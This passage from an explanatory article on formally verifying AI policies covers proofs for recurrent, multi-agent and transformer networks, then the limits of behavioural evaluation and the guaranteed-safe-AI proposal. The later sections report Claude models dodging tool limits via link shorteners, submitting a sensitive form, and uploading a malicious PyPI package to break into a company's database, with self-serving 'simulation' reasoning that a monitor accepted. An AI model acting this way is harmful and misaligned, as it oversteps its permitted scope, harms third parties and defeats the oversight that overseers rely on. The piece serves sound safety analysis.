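Another approach is to model the camera. In 2021, Sydney Katz and colleagues trained a network to generate the images that a camera on a taxiing aircraft would take, given the aircraft's position and heading and a few numbers that represented other differences between images. Joining this generator to the network that steers the aircraft gives one network with a handful of meaningful inputs, which a verifier can analyse in the usual way. The proof covers every image that the generator can produce but no others, so it excludes snow on the runway if the generator never learned to produce it.

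### Changes to the network after the proof

A proof depends on the exact weights, so retraining voids it, even if the new network earns the same reward. The copies of Aurora learned different rules from the same data, so a property proved for one copy may not hold for another. Rounding the weights to fewer digits to make the network run faster also voids the proof, because it changes the function the network computes.

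The simplest remedy is to run the verifier again. This is practical for the Aurora properties that took seconds to check, but not if a query takes hours and the agent keeps learning while in use. An old proof can sometimes still be useful. If it showed that the output always stays above 0.1, and a second proof shows that the new output never differs from the old one by more than 0.1 in the same range, the new output is still positive. But the second proof requires a verification query about two networks, which may be as hard as the original query.

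### Policies with memory

Aurora bases each decision on its last ten sets of readings. A robot that sees someone step behind a pillar may need to remember this for much longer. For such tasks, designers often use a recurrent network, which stores a list of numbers called its hidden state and updates it with every new observation. The same observation can therefore lead to different actions, depending on what came before.

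Marzari and colleagues define a violation for such a policy $f$ as

$$\exists\, h \in \mathcal{H}^{*} \ \text{ such that } \ f(h, o) \in \mathcal{Y},$$

where $o$ is the current observation, $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of unsafe outputs, and $\mathcal{H}^{*}$ contains only the hidden states that some real history could produce. The difficulty is that nobody has a practical way to describe $\mathcal{H}^{*}$.

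An example is a robot with two memory cells that both start at zero. At each step, both cells halve their value and add the same sensor reading, which lies between 0 and 1. The cells are therefore always equal, and neither ever reaches 2. The robot drives forward when the first cell exceeds the second by more than 1, which can never happen. A verifier that keeps separate limits for each cell finds only that both lie between 0 and 2. Those limits allow the first cell to be close to 2 while the second is 0, so the verifier raises a false alarm.

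In this example, an engineer could add the rule that the cells are equal. The patterns in a trained network are much harder to find, and they depend on the policy, because its actions determine what it observes next. Aurora avoids the problem because its memory is a sliding window, which follows one simple rule.

Existing methods rely on strong assumptions to get around this. Some copy the network once for each step, which covers only a fixed number of steps. Others require a known model of the environment, or round the hidden state to a finite number of values. Rounding each of 64 memory cells to ten levels would give $10^{64}$ combinations. Marzari and colleagues note that even with a perfect test for whether a hidden state is possible, describing all the unsafe states exactly would be at least as hard as counting a network's violations.

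### Several agents at once

When agents work as a team, each usually acts on its own observations and memory. Marzari and colleagues propose that a cooperative team violates a property if at least one member can reach a hidden state in which it acts unsafely. A verifier can then check the members separately and in parallel, which limits the computation needed. They do not establish when separate checks are enough to show that the whole team is safe.

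Agents that each pass a check alone are often not safe together. Suppose two robots stand at opposite ends of a narrow corridor, and each enters only if it sees that the corridor is empty. If both look at the same moment, both enter and meet in the middle. Each robot has obeyed its rule, so a check of either one alone would find no fault.

To find the collision, a verifier has to consider the robots' positions together, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the team. Ten robots that can each be in 100 places have $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$, joint positions, not counting the possible states of each robot's memory. Communication between the robots adds more possibilities.

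Some properties depend on several agents, such as a requirement that no sender on a shared link gets less than a tenth of the capacity. A proof about one copy of Aurora can treat the other senders as part of an unpredictable environment, but if they may send as fast as they like, no policy can guarantee a fair share. The proof therefore needs assumptions about how the other senders behave. If some of them are opponents, it also has to allow for strategies that are still unknown, as the ring attack on KataGo was before its discovery.

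### Transformers

Language models use a type of network called a transformer, which processes a sequence of items such as tokens (words or pieces of words). In each layer, a step called attention combines information from the items, giving more weight to those that seem relevant:

$$\text{output} = \sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Here $v_i$ is the information from item $i$, and $s_i$ is a score for its relevance. The formula for the weights $w_i$ is called softmax.

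Splitting each neuron into two linear cases does not work for attention, because softmax is curved everywhere and attention also multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. A verifier can bound these curves, but the bounds are often loose. For example, if every item has the value 1, the output is exactly 1, because the weights always add up to 1. But if the scores can vary between −1 and 1 and the verifier bounds each weight separately, its bounds on the output are 0.24 and 1.76 for two items, and 0.14 and 7.3 for a thousand. Adding the rule that the weights sum to 1 removes this error, but similar errors arise in every layer when the items have different values.

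The length of the input causes another problem. Aurora always has 30 inputs, whereas a language model's text gets longer with every token, and a fact near the beginning may affect an action thousands of tokens later. Marzari and colleagues say that existing abstractions are hard to scale to such networks and do not easily represent this use of past information. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. Text also has no obvious equivalent of a small range of readings, since adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of an instruction.

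Existing proofs concern very small transformers, such as the image classifiers in the verification competition. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proved minimum levels of accuracy for small transformers that pick the largest number from a short list. They shortened the proofs by working out how the networks did the task. The shorter proofs needed more of this understanding, and small errors with no pattern built up and weakened the results. A model that writes software is far larger, and its task has no correct answer as simple as the largest number in a list.

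### Why "no harmful action" is not yet a formula

A language model that browses websites or runs commands is also an agent with a policy. Its state is the text so far, including the results of earlier commands, and its action is the next command. Developers train such agents by reinforcement learning, which can teach them to exploit flaws in their grading. Even if a verifier could handle networks of this size, it would still need a property to check.

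Dalrymple and colleagues consider the requirement that an AI system never takes an action that could plausibly cause harm to a person. Turning this requirement into a formula would mean defining both harm and causation. They cite theoretical proposals for each, but say that neither is easy to formalise in general.

The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) show how much an ordinary description leaves undefined. In one group, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. A formula would need to define which forms are sensitive, how to recognise a real website and when submitting the form is allowed. In another group, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. A formula that forbids contacting these services would be easy to write, but it would block only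 that one workaround.

Whether an action is harmful can also depend on facts outside the text the model receives. Breaking into a simulated server is the task in a cybersecurity exercise, but the same commands sent to a real company's server are an attack. If the two servers send back the same replies, the model receives the same text in both cases, so no property of the text and the command alone can distinguish the exercise from the attack.

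Developers can prove narrower properties about the ordinary software around a model, for example that programs inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer, cannot open a network connection. Such a proof doesn't involve the neural network, but it also needs a correct description of the software's environment. In September 2026, Anthropic published its assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In each, the instructions said that the model had no Internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

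### What behavioural evaluation establishes

Developers offer an argument based on tests, monitoring and experience instead of a proof. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents a chain of claims about misalignment, meaning a tendency to act against what the developers intend. It claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Support for this last claim includes experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to cause misalignment, and an assessment of the models' behaviour. Other claims concern safeguards that would limit the damage. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

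Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. An argument that depends on limited capabilities gets weaker as models become more capable. The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

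In the most serious of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic says its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested the model on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and could not be solved within its permitted scope.

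Searching records of past behaviour has limits as well. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had Internet access, and staff found a fourth incident there in August. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts, using an automatic filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is good evidence about those transcripts, as far as the filter and the reviewing model can be trusted, but it does not show what the models would do in situations absent from the transcripts.

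It can also be hard to tell why a model acted as it did. In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because, according to their written reasoning, they believed the targets were part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that this reasoning was biased towards carrying on with the task. When the researchers showed individual pieces of the evidence to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The researchers then restarted the original run from several points with stronger signs that the Internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly behaved the same way, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

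Repeating a scenario lets researchers compare models. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30 per cent. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world.

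A rate measured in one test may be a poor guide to the rate in another. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate evaluation by AISI, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 Internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, this puts the rate under those conditions between about 11 and 35 per cent. The result does not give a rate for ordinary use, where nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack and the usual safeguards are on.

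Building evaluations that are representative of behaviour in use is an open research problem, according to Anthropic. Cotra (2026) goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, saying there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She writes that companies report results on alignment tests, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game those tests.

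### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers should aim for mathematical guarantees even for very capable AI. Their case has four premises:

1. AI systems that could do as much damage as an aircraft or a nuclear power plant should meet standards at least as strict, and their developers should have to show that they do.
2. Tests alone cannot show this.
3. A guarantee can, if it combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, the specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure that others can check.
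4. People can build these components, and the resulting systems can compete with those that have no guarantee.

The proposal cites the history of bridges to support strict standards. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. The example supports using mathematical models, but not necessarily formal proof. Engineers made bridges safer with approximate theories, generous safety margins and inspections, without proving that a bridge would survive every possible event. The proposal allows for this, since it accepts either a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

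The premise about testing has strong support. OpenAI's ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. A developer could also hide a trigger for bad behaviour that is cryptographically hard for testers to detect.

The same paper describes ways to strengthen tests, such as combining safeguards. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 cases, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million cases. But independence is hard to secure. Anthropic found that a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the PyPI incident. The model mistakenly reasoned that the environment was simulated as it took the harmful actions, and the monitor accepted that reasoning.

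The strongest objections concern the world model. A proof is about a description of the world, and only observation can show whether that description is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues criticise testing for assuming that conditions in use will resemble those in the test, but a world model built from past observations needs a similar assumption. They propose including more possibilities than are likely to occur, and using a range of models when nobody knows which is right. This works for a car, because the model can include weaker brakes than the car probably has. It works less well for an agent that sends emails. If the model allows readers to respond in any way, almost any message could lead to harm, and the verifier would have to reject it.

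The specification raises similar difficulties. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest defining harm separately for each setting, or using several specifications at once, possibly learned from data. The first option is the most promising, since engineers already write such definitions for aircraft and medical devices. A learned specification brings back the original problem, because someone has to check that it matches what people want in cases the data did not cover.

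Large language models are also too big for any verifier to analyse. But Dalrymple and colleagues define the guarantee as covering the whole system, including the software and hardware around the model. A small, verified program could check each action, much as a shield does, or the model could write a controller that a verifier then checks. The guarantee would come from the check, so nobody would need to trust the model that wrote the controller. If no proof can be found, Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a risk estimate that approaches the correct value as the computer does more work. This is much weaker than a proof, because the estimate may still be wrong at any given moment.

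Progress since 2024 has mostly been on verifiers for small physical systems, such as RAIL and CLIPPER, which proposal co-author Clark Barrett helped to develop. A world model for a general-purpose agent would have to cover far more than motion.

AI-written proofs can speed up part of verification. AI systems now write long mathematical proofs that a computer can check line by line, and one of them wrote the verifier Vibecheck. They could help most with barrier functions and invariants, which are hard to find but easier to check. A wrong suggestion would waste some time, but a sound checker would reject it. But faster proof-writing does not guarantee that a proof exists. A network that contains a violation cannot be proved safe, and if a network is safe only because of many unrelated details, every proof may be too long to be practical.

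AI systems can also draft specifications and world models, but no program can check these against what people want or how the world behaves. A logically valid proof that assumes a car always brakes as well as it does on a dry road would pass the checker, but the car could still crash in the rain.
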